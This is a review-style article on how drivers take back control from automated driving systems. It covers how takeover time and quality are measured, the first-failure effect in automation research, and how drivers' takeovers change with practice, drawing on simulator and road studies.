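# Practice, Familiarity and Trust in Repeated Takeovers from Automated Driving

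## What a takeover is and how it is measured

Some cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for part of a journey. A takeover occurs when the driver resumes control from such an automated driving system. The driver may be responding to a takeover request, which is a signal from the car to resume control, or may take over without a request after seeing a hazard ahead. Research on takeovers has grown rapidly since about 2010, most of it in driving simulators. Much of it concerns how quickly people who have been reading or watching a film can drive competently again, and whether they get better at this with experience.

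### From request to manual driving

In a 2013 experiment reported in *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put drivers in a BMW simulator where the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The drivers worked at a visual task on a screen, half of them on a handheld tablet. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and that they need not watch the road unless it alerted them. After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the driver's own lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel as a request to take over. Half of the drivers had seven seconds before they would hit the wreck, or about 230 metres at full speed, and the other half had five seconds. The time from the request until the system reaches its limit or the car reaches the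 hazard is called the time budget.

Drivers in the seven-second group had to look up from the screen, put both hands back on the wheel, understand what lay ahead, check whether the middle lane was free, and choose between stopping and going round. Those who braked did so 3.10 seconds after the tone on average, when the car had covered about 100 of its 230 metres. The first deliberate steering movement came at 3.65 seconds. The driver still had to get past the wreck and settle into the new lane. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides an emergency takeover into a reaction phase, a control phase and a recovery phase. Stable manual driving returns only with the recovery phase.

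The stages of a takeover overlap. In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues describe three processes that start together at the request. The hands and feet return to the controls, the eyes move to the road and scan it, and the driver makes sense of the scene and selects an action. The slowest process holds up the rest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide to brake long before finding somewhere to put the food. After acting, the driver enters a feedback loop, seeing how the car responds and correcting the first action if it was wrong.

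### Who watches the road

The engineering society SAE International rates driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that never needs a driver), and the car in the BMW simulator corresponds to Level 3. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives and watches the road under set conditions, and the driver must respond when asked. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to act at short notice. A Level 3 driver may therefore be watching a film when a takeover begins, while a Level 2 driver should already know what the traffic is doing.

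Level 3 has not sold well. BMW introduced its system in March 2024 for an extra 6,000 euros. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, it worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, and Mercedes's system eventually reached 95 km/h. Both makers have now dropped the feature from their flagship models. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes this to the technology's high cost and few uses, and reports a shift to "Level 2+", a trade name for more capable systems that the driver still supervises. The consultancy ABI Research believes that rules outside China leave little room for Level 3. Mercedes plans to offer hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph in the United States from spring 2027, as DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

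*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, and 458 of those averages came from Level 3 or above. Nearly all the studies used simulators and gave the driver a request, whereas Level 2 drivers on real roads often get none. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 of them closely, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Where the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The drivers recorded their trips with openpilot, an add-on driving system, and many contributed the data themselves, so they are probably keener on the technology than most. Still, the finding shows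 a gap in the simulator work, because without a request nobody can say exactly when to start measuring takeover time.

### Takeover time

Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first control input. The international standard ISO 21959 puts the end point at "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Human Factors*), a review of 100 articles, explains that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Gold and colleagues chose those thresholds to exclude small movements that only steady the car. The review adopts the later end point, partly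 because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. Because the same takeover can have two different takeover times, comparisons between laboratories need care.

Average takeover times vary widely between studies, even with a common definition. Liang and colleagues cite a range of study averages from Zhang and colleagues of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. For real cars, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. They conclude that road and simulator times can differ substantially.

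Much of the spread in takeover times comes from what experimenters asked participants to do, not from differences in their reflexes. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, participants had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

Most takeover times are short but some are very long, so an average also obscures the slowest drivers. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study of non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers warned against using data from emergencies to set the lead time for ordinary handovers, and asked designers to accommodate the full range of drivers instead of the mean or median. Zhang and colleagues add that collision risk comes from the outliers, such as a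 driver who has fallen asleep. A driver who never responds has no takeover time and is left out of the average, which makes performance look better than it is.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover quality is how safely the driver handles the situation after resuming control. The BMW experiment shows that drivers can react faster but take over less safely. Drivers given five seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average, a second sooner than those given seven. But they glanced less often at the mirrors and over the shoulder, and three of them ran short of time and came to needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

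The evidence that the five-second group drove more harshly is weaker. Its peak acceleration, which includes braking and cornering, averaged 6.81 m/s², against 5.67 m/s² in the seven-second group, but with only 15 and 13 drivers the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups differed clearly from people who had been driving manually all along, who encountered the same crash scene with less than half the acceleration. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but if a car had been in the blind spot, some of these apparently successful takeovers could have ended in a collision.

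Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out, covering the car's movements and the driver's behaviour, bodily state and opinions, and find no agreed standard among them. A popular choice is the minimum time to collision, the fewest seconds that separated the car from an impact, assuming speeds and paths stayed the same. Drivers can raise this minimum by braking hard, but that is unpleasant and may endanger the car behind, so a higher value does not always mean a safer takeover. On real roads, Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The drivers did not necessarily respond badly, since the gap keeps shrinking until the car has slowed enough. But the result does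 mean that the riskiest moment often comes after the driver has taken control, when takeover time is no longer being measured.

The speed and quality of a takeover also seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested 57 drivers in nine simulated takeovers each, with a seven-second time budget. Drivers who understood the scene better responded sooner, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's abilities exceeded the demands of the moment.

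The time budget has to cover both parts. The 2026 review writes it as a sum:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the part of the time budget left for the manoeuvre after the driver first touches the controls. Researchers have recommended budgets between 5 and 15 seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from those recommendations, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. By this rough estimate, the buffer makes up more than two thirds of the time a driver needs. Liang and colleagues also propose an inverted-U relation, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly worsen, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. This is a sketch of the likely relation, and nobody has yet fitted a curve to it.

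### How fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, the long budget delayed the takeover by 1.35 seconds on average. Their statistical model gives a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent takeover and 3.43 seconds for the same takeover without urgency. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a larger delay of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds without time pressure, depending on what else the driver is doing.

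To explain this, Zhang and colleagues borrow Summala's 2000 distinction, made for braking in ordinary traffic, between a driver's ability to act quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and shifts into a better seating position before taking the wheel. The same distinction may explain why the pooled studies show no consistent effect of age on takeover time, although older people have slower simple reactions. Perhaps most takeovers do not require drivers to react as fast as they physically can. Simulators further complicate the results, since people who know they cannot get hurt have less reason to hurry.

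This problem also affects studies of learning. Suppose a driver takes three seconds to respond to the first request and two to respond to the fifth. The driver may have become better at taking over, or may have concluded that the experimenter likes a quick response. A driver who takes four seconds at the fifth request may have learned the most, having found that there is time to look.

### Five changes under one name

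In experiments, drivers take over faster the second time than the first. At least five changes could explain this, so it may not be due to learning alone, and a change that shortens takeover time may not improve takeover quality.

- Getting used to the simulator, with its odd pedals and weightless steering, can make a driver both quicker and smoother without making that person any safer in a real car.
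- Practising the movements, such as dropping the tablet and finding the brake, shortens takeover time, but it raises quality only if the driver spends the time saved on looking around.
- Expectancy, or how strongly the driver anticipates that an event is about to happen, also shortens takeover time, though a driver braced for a wreck ahead may swerve before checking the next lane.
- A better mental model, meaning the driver's understanding of what the system does, where it stops working and what it asks of the driver, may lengthen takeover time and improve quality, because someone who knows that ten seconds remain can afford to use them.
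- Growing trust may draw the driver deeper into other tasks and so delay and worsen the response, while an alarming failure may reduce trust and bring the driver's eyes back to the road.

Most experiments mix these together. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many published takeover times come from drivers who had already had some practice. Gold and colleagues avoided this by comparing separate groups. In the experiment with nine takeovers per driver, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the start of a drive, and Eriksson and Stanton left 30 to 45 seconds between requests. A participant who has just had eight requests has good reason to expect a ninth. A driver on the road has no such reason, because the next request may be months away. It is unclear whether what drivers learn about the movements or the system lasts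 long enough to help those who are rarely asked to take over.

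## Why the first failure differs from later ones

People tend to handle the first failure of an automated system worse than later ones, which psychologists call the first-failure effect. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) explains that people who have only seen a system work do not expect it to stop. People check a reliable system less and less, so they may not notice a problem. If they do, they may not understand it, because they remember little about actions the machine took for them.

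Wickens's definition of failure includes automation that works as designed but not as its user expects, as well as automation with a fault. A conditionally automated car that issues a takeover request at roadworks is doing what its engineers intended, but it has failed from the point of view of a driver who thought it could manage roadworks.

The first-failure effect appears in people who already know the task, so it differs from the ordinary inexperience that also makes first attempts worse. In one experiment that Wickens describes, participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the target coordinates were wrong, the line led into a table, and the hazard warning failed too. Participants were fastest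 and most accurate with the autopilot while it worked, but performed worst with it when it failed.

In another experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into another's path. The participants resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure, but the drop was much smaller among the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side.

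Inexperience with the task can hardly explain these results. But both experiments compared a first failure with automation that was working, so they do not show that a second failure would have gone better.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud noise, while surprise is a mismatch between an event and what the person expected. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* uses the term "frame" for the pilot's current explanation of what is going on. Surprise arises when events contradict the frame by more than a certain threshold. The pilot must then make a deliberate effort to work out what is wrong and find a better explanation. Stress makes this harder and may push the pilot towards a familiar explanation that only partly fits. A long period of automatic flight can leave pilots especially unprepared.

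Startle and surprise have different triggers. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used sudden, loud or immediately threatening events to startle pilots in a flight simulator, and rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to surprise them. The researchers included more scenarios meant to surprise than to startle because they expected that surprising enough pilots would be difficult.

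Startle and surprise can occur separately. A loud tone before a motorway exit may startle a driver who knew the exit was coming, while a car that fails to slow for a queue may surprise its driver without any sudden noise. The first-failure effect has more to do with surprise, since a loud tone can startle a driver at the fifth request as well as the first. A gentler tone might reduce startle, but it would not correct a driver's belief that the car can handle everything.

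### Early experiments with very few failures

In the 1980s, aviation researchers began to worry that reliable automation would make people complacent, meaning they would stop monitoring it properly. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this on 40 university students. Each student watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out conflicts, but it missed two, one about midway through the first half-hour and the other near the end of the session. The researchers had told these students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching them was an important part of the job.

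The aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to spot the first conflict that the aid missed, twice the 14.1 seconds that unaided students needed for the same conflict. At the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In this apparent first-failure effect, the gap closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down by nearly ten seconds, as people usually do on this task over two hours. The aided students improved by only about two seconds. The first miss may have made them more watchful, offsetting their fatigue, or they may have been slow throughout. Judged by misses instead of speed, they did better on the first failure, since all 20 eventually found the first missed conflict, whereas five failed to find the second.

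In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant only one failure to find. They used a flight simulation with three tasks: tracking a target, managing fuel and watching the engine instruments. One group did all three at once, a second only monitored the engines, and a third had the simple task of watching for a visual signal. Participants doing all three tasks were worse at detecting a failure of the automation than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten.

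The group with the simple visual task also did worse late in the session, so part of the decline probably reflects the ordinary difficulty of watching for something rare. Participants who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. A driver reading in a conditionally automated car is more like the group with three tasks, although the car should at least sound an alert. The experiment shows that one rare failure can be enough to reveal poor monitoring, but not whether people improve after the first failure, because nobody had a second. Parasuraman's later review with Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats attention as central to complacency.

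### Very rare events in the cockpit

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, compared first events with later ones directly. They pooled 25 flight simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. Borrowing from the writer Nassim Taleb, they called the first such event in a study a "black swan" and any later one a "gray swan". They then counted how often pilots failed to notice each kind:

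| Where the event appeared | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Both together | 48% | 29% |

When a later failure involved a different system from the first, the pilots had not practised the response, so any improvement probably came from realising that failures could happen in this simulator.

The effect appeared only for events outside the window. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that pilots bring expectations from real flying, where something unusual on the instrument panel is much more common than an obstacle ahead. The first cockpit event in the simulator may therefore not have been a true surprise. If so, whether a failure counts as a first depends on what a person experienced before the experiment as well as during it.

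Differences between the studies may exaggerate the effect. Many of the first events outside the window occurred while pilots were using a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel and tends to hold their gaze inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first outside events with this display and 33% without it. Counting only the first events without the display reduces the gap from later events, of which pilots missed 23%, from 27 percentage points to 10. This comparison is rough because some of the later events may also have involved the display.

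The size of the gap bears on whether a first failure is just a very unexpected event or something different in kind. A classic formula in psychology, the Hick-Hyman law, relates response time to the probability *p* of an event:

Response time = a + b × log₂(1/*p*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for the person and task. Each halving of the probability adds the same amount of time, so the predicted time grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Wickens and colleagues argue that, in practice, people respond slowly to somewhat surprising events but may miss truly surprising ones.

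They tested this with a computer model that simulates where a pilot looks. The simulated gaze goes more often to places where the pilot expects something to happen, and the model counts an event as missed if the gaze does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers set expectancy to zero for first events and to 0.2 for later ones. The real gap of 27 points was about 2.7 times the model's, which puts the model's gap at about 10 points. One explanation they offer for the difference is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, and the other is the highway display. The display may be enough to explain it, because the rough comparison above also gave a gap of about 10 points.

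### Expectation and braking

Research on ordinary driving indicates roughly how much surprise delays braking. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Marc Green's much-cited review of 2000 identified expectancy as the main influence on how fast drivers brake. Green estimated 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when drivers fully anticipate the event, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for surprises such as an object suddenly entering the car's path. At 120 km/h, a car travels more than 25 metres in the time between the fastest and slowest of these responses.

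Other researchers soon objected that Green's figures ignore urgency. Green assigned 1.25 seconds to common events like a yellow light, but the median response is under 1.0 second when a traffic light turns yellow and the stop line is close. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reported a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object across four sets of braking experiments, which is also faster than Green's figure for surprises.

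Part of the disagreement is about when to start timing the driver's response. In a widely used 1986 experiment by Olson and Sivak, drivers who had encountered an obstacle went back and said where they had first seen it. One criticism, published on Green's website, Visual Expert, is that the drivers knew about the obstacle by then. Timing from when the driver first perceives the object, instead of when it first becomes visible, also leaves out the time taken to notice it, which may be the slowest part of responding to a first failure.

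Markkula and colleagues argue that braking depends on how the situation develops, including how fast the car is closing on the one ahead. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, a 2022 paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, also objects to fixed reaction times and adds that many real conflicts have no single moment when the stimulus begins. It instead models response timing based on how far events depart from what the road user expected.

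Green's figures therefore give stronger support to the claim that expectation matters than to any particular number of seconds. They also come from people who were already driving, whereas someone watching a film in a conditionally automated car has to look up and get into position first. Adding 0.75 seconds to an ordinary takeover time would not, then, give a reliable estimate for a first failure.

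### One measurement per person

A participant can experience a first failure only once. Hooey and colleagues note that simulator studies of unexpected events often yield a single data point per person, which makes firm conclusions difficult. Many such studies involve only eight to ten pilots. If five out of ten miss an event, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Researchers can measure routine performance many times in the same ten people, so they know far more about it. Wickens (2001), in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise*, complained that most attention research covers typical behaviour, even though surprising events often trigger accidents.

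Studies of takeovers usually lose the first response in one of two ways. Most include a training session with takeover requests, so the first request takes place before the measurements start. Others measure the first response but average it with later ones. If each participant does *n* takeovers and all those after the first take equally long, then:

Average time = later time + (first time − later time) / *n*

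Suppose the first takeover lasts 4 seconds and each of the next five lasts 2.5. The average is 2.75 seconds, so the first takeover's 1.5-second delay adds only 0.25 seconds to it. If participants practice a takeover beforehand, the delay may disappear completely. Researchers often vary the order of conditions between participants so that each comes first equally often. This makes the comparison between conditions fair, but the average still obscures the first response.

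Making the failures unpredictable does not stop participants from expecting them either. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), researchers randomised the events and varied the intervals between them, but participants still came to expect failures, perhaps because people in a simulator can guess that the researchers have planned something.

It takes a lot of preparation to truly surprise a driver. For *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, researchers had people drive their own cars on real roads for long enough to relax and stop expecting anything unusual. They then staged the braking incident, after which those drivers were no longer unsuspecting.

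The radar experiment shows that even a careful comparison of the same people's responses to a first and second failure mixes the effect of the first failure with the effects of fatigue and practice. A better design would give one group failures after 20 and 60 minutes and another group a single failure after 60 minutes. Both groups would be equally tired at the 60-minute failure, but only one would have seen the system fail before.

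### What counts as a first failure

A driver might take over fifty times at motorway exits, always with ample time, and then get a first urgent request because of a crash ahead. The driver will recognise the tone and can probably reach the wheel and pedals quickly. But the driver has also learned from the fifty routine handovers that the tone means there is no hurry, so the urgency comes as a surprise.

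As preparation for a failure, those fifty handovers resemble the hours participants spent with the faultless robotic arm, because the system did what the driver expected every time. They might even do harm if the car then reached a hazard without issuing a request, because the driver would have learned that the car always gives notice. The cockpit miss rates are more relevant to this silent failure than to an urgent request with a loud tone.

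Some drivers have read that the system can fail before they first experience a failure. The aided students in the radar experiment were in the same position, and they still took twice as long as the unaided students to find the first missed conflict. They all found it, however, so the instruction may have helped. Thackray and Touchstone had no group that was unaware of the aid's limits, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

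Hooey and colleagues are more optimistic about warnings. They attribute the lower miss rate for later events to forewarning and suggest that reminding pilots of possible hazards could have a similar effect. But their analysis excluded studies in which pilots had received training or cues about the event. The "forewarned" pilots had experienced an earlier event, which may be more convincing than being told about one.

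After a long period without failures, the next one may also affect a driver like a first failure. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, starts from the prediction that drivers monitor the car more closely as soon as it fails, then gradually relax as it works reliably again. If that is right, a driver whose car last failed two years ago may remember the failure well but be no more prepared for the next one than someone who has never experienced one.

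## How takeovers change over repeated requests

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over about one second faster at their second request than at their first. The gain is large, since the mean takeover time across those studies was 2.72 seconds. Later requests seem to bring smaller gains, but there is less evidence about them. It is also less certain that drivers who respond sooner drive more safely afterwards.

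### The second takeover

To estimate the effect of practice, Zhang and colleagues compared the average times of the first and second takeovers within each experiment that measured both. The equipment and type of request were generally the same both times, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues then averaged the differences across experiments, giving small and large experiments equal weight, and found that the second takeover was 1.00 second faster. By the same method, they found that using a handheld device delayed a takeover by 1.33 seconds, so one previous takeover had almost as large an effect as not using a handheld device.

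The estimated effect of a previous takeover comes from between six and 17 of the 129 studies. Each comparison used four to 17 studies, and this one must have used at least six because its result was significant, which was not possible with fewer. Zhang and colleagues also ran two analyses on all 520 averages, but the 18 variables they coded for these did not include the driver's previous takeovers.

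The effect of practice is harder to isolate than other effects because researchers cannot reverse the order of a driver's first and second takeovers. By the second takeover, drivers are also more used to the simulator and expect further requests.

In another of the comparisons, drivers who could anticipate a request, for example because requests came at regular intervals, responded 0.54 seconds faster than drivers who could not. If a first request makes the second about as predictable, this expectancy would explain roughly half of the one-second gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.54 seconds comes from five or fewer studies with different participants.

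The average also combines drivers who took over twice in one session with drivers who returned to the same scenario in a second session, so it cannot show whether a break between takeovers helps or harms.

Most of the pooled studies tested the same people several times, so their averages already include some effect of practice. *Highly automated driving* avoided this problem by giving each of its 113 drivers a single critical takeover, on the grounds that such events will be rare on real roads. Even these drivers went through a training phase first. The design needs many participants, and it cannot show how drivers improve with repeated takeovers.

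Zhang and colleagues analysed takeover time, not takeover quality. They found that conditions with shorter average takeover times also had less spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). If practice works in the same way, it may most help the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. But this correlation comes from comparing experimental conditions, not from following drivers over repeated requests.

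### From the second request to the twentieth

In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) used 753 simulator takeovers to build models that predict how drivers perform. The time budget, traffic density and the number of takeovers the driver had done strongly influenced performance. The task the driver had been doing, the driver's age and the lane mattered less. The models also accurately predicted takeover time and crash probability in 729 further takeovers from five other experiments, most run by unrelated researchers.

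The equations in Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, a doctoral thesis that also used 753 takeovers, show how repetition enters such a model. The data came from 203 drivers in six experiments. Leaving out the other variables, the final equation for takeover time is:

Takeover time = constant − 0.571 × ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of takeovers the driver has done, including the current one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of *n* shortens the takeover by 0.40 seconds. Takeover time therefore falls as much between the second and fourth takeovers as between the tenth and twentieth, and each extra takeover reduces it by less than the one before.

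Gold also measured how soon drivers looked up from a screen after the request. They took 0.47 seconds on average, and repetition had no detectable effect on this time. Practised drivers therefore seem to save time after looking up, when they have to understand the scene, choose what to do and reach the controls.

All 203 drivers had experienced at least one request in a practice drive, so the counts in the data start at two. Extending the equation back to a true first takeover gives a gain of only 0.40 seconds from the first to the second, less than half of what Zhang and colleagues found. The difference may arise because the first takeover is unusually slow, as research on first failures would suggest, and does not lie on the same curve as later ones. The logarithmic curve may also be the wrong shape, as Gold chose it in advance based on general theories of learning.

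The data are also uneven, because takeovers beyond the first few came mainly from one experiment, in which the counts ran from nine to 20. That experiment also had the longest time budget, 7.78 seconds instead of the planned seven, because the speedometer mistakenly showed 120 km/h when the simulated car was doing only 107. The most practised drivers therefore tended to have the most time, and the model cannot fully separate the effects of practice and time budget. Gold warns that the size of the time savings from training should be interpreted carefully.

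In a new experiment with 30 drivers, the model predicted an average takeover time of 1.95 seconds on an empty road, but the drivers took 2.54. That error was larger than the gain from doubling the amount of practice. With ten vehicles per kilometre, the model predicted 3.24 seconds and the drivers took 3.01. Gold suggests that the instructions may have affected the results, since these drivers had read newspaper articles and watched a video promoting automated cars.

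### Whether practised drivers take over better

The thesis also contains models of takeover quality. The table below gives the change that their final equations predict each time the number of takeovers doubles, with all else equal.

| Measure | Change with each doubling |
|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.40 s shorter |
| Minimum time to collision, drivers who did not brake | 0.36 s longer |
| Minimum time to collision, drivers who braked | 0.29 s longer |
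| Peak sideways acceleration, drivers who did not brake | 0.19 m/s² lower |
| Peak sideways acceleration, drivers who braked | No effect in the model |
| Odds of braking | 54% lower |
| Odds of a crash | 59% lower |

On these measures, practised drivers respond sooner and take over more safely. The most important result is the fall in crashes, which would lower a 10% chance of a crash to about 4%. But this result is based on only 35 crashes and narrowly reached statistical significance. Many real drivers would make room for a driver changing lanes, but the other cars in the simulator never did, so the crash rates themselves may not apply to real roads.

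Practice may have improved takeover quality mainly by getting drivers to start the manoeuvre sooner, rather than by making them more skilled at it. While a car approaches a stationary wreck at constant speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. A driver who makes the same swerve 0.40 seconds sooner therefore has a time to collision 0.40 seconds longer, which is about the gain in the table for drivers who did not brake. A driver who starts sooner can also change lanes more gently.

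Some drivers brake to give themselves time to decide, so practised drivers may brake less because they decide faster. They may also have learned the solution to this particular problem. A stationary obstacle blocked the car's lane in every experiment, and someone who has steered round it three times may do so again without considering the alternatives. That would count as an improvement in these experiments, but it might not carry over to a different hazard. The models do not include mirror or shoulder checks, so a driver who had stopped making them could still score well.

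Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, looked at takeovers that drivers chose to make without a request. Their 104 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and completed 304 drives, about half of them with voluntary takeovers. With no request and no hazard, there was no obvious moment from which to measure takeover time. The researchers instead measured how steadily people drove in the four seconds after the switch. On both of their scales, a lower number means steadier driving:

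| Voluntary takeover | Cases | Speed control | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 109 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Second | 37 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Third or later | 14 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

The speed-control score measures how much the car's acceleration fluctuated. It fell by 30% from the first takeover to the third and later ones, while the steering score did not change. Steering may have had little room to improve because it was already steadier than in takeovers that the car requested, where the steering score averaged 0.17.

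The improvement in speed control may be due entirely to which drivers took over again, rather than to learning. Drivers chose whether to take over again, so the few who took over three times may have been better or more confident from the start. Comparing those drivers with their own first attempts would help settle this, but the published averages include everyone who took over at least once.

Ansar and Farooq report that, in requested takeovers, drivers who had switched control before were less likely to take an "unsafe" time to respond, defined as more than 3.55 seconds. They set this limit by multiplying the average response time of 2.63 seconds by 1.35 to allow for surprise. They also excluded drives that ended in a crash. The result therefore adds to the evidence that experience makes drivers respond faster, but it does not show that experience makes takeovers safer.

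### Three days on the road

Most simulator experiments fit all their takeovers into one visit. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (*Accident Analysis & Prevention*, 2023), Dillmann, Den Hartigh and colleagues instead had 21 people ride for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. They rode on a typical German commuter highway in a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person does the driving that participants think is automated.

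Almost all the requests were routine, and drivers could respond at their own pace. They took about 5.62 seconds on average to respond. Their response times did not change within a ride but fell by 0.72 seconds over the three rides.

This pattern is surprising because people usually learn fastest at the start, so the largest gain would be expected within the first ride. One possible explanation is that drivers were learning throughout each ride but also becoming more absorbed in other things, and the two effects cancelled out. By the next day, their attention would have recovered, and they would have kept what they had learned. Their eye movements are consistent with this. During each ride, drivers spent a growing share of the time looking away from the road, and their longest glances away became longer, but neither measure rose across the three days.

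The gain within a ride may also have been too small to detect. If the 0.72 seconds built up gradually over all three rides, each ride contributed only about a quarter of a second, which is hard to detect among 21 people with average times above five seconds. Sleep may also have contributed, since people sometimes perform a newly practised movement better the next day. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group all three rides on the same day and another group one ride a day.

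Drivers may also have changed how they prepared to take over. At first, a driver with no reason to hurry might adjust the seat and find a place for a phone before taking the wheel. By the third day, the same driver might keep the seat in the driving position and the phone near a pocket. This would save time on the road as well as in an experiment, but it would be more a change of habit than an improvement in driving.

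At the end of the third ride, the drivers received one urgent request and took 5.28 seconds to respond. The researchers found no difference between this takeover and the routine ones in the same ride. The figure for routine takeovers is 5.62 seconds, but if that is the average over all three days and drivers improved steadily, a routine takeover on the third day took about 5.3 seconds.

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, urgency shortened takeovers by more than a second. Perhaps these 21 drivers had learned from three days of routine requests that there was no hurry, or did not recognise that this request was different. A modest difference could also have gone undetected in such a small group. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 150 metres in 5.28 seconds. We cannot tell from the experiment whether practice helped with the urgent request, because there was no unpractised group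 for comparison.

Other road studies also suggest that one or two takeovers are not enough practice. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, conclude that people need repeated exposure before they can fully resume control with ease. They also recommend that the car give drivers clear guidance on what to do, with signals that don't startle them. Drivers may therefore be learning partly how a particular car's controls and displays work, and a clearer design could reduce the practice they need.

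In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation as they used a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system issues a series of reminders when it detects that a driver is not engaged, and it eventually locks out drivers who do not respond. Over the month, the drivers generally answered the reminders faster and had fewer lockouts. This shows that people learn to respond to a car's signals in everyday use. But answering a reminder to pay attention demands much less of a driver than taking over, and drivers can learn to do it without becoming better at handling a hazard.

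### The shape of the learning curve

Psychologists often describe the effect of practice with a power law, in which people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For takeover time, it can take this form:

T(n) = T∞ + (T1 − T∞) × n^(−b)

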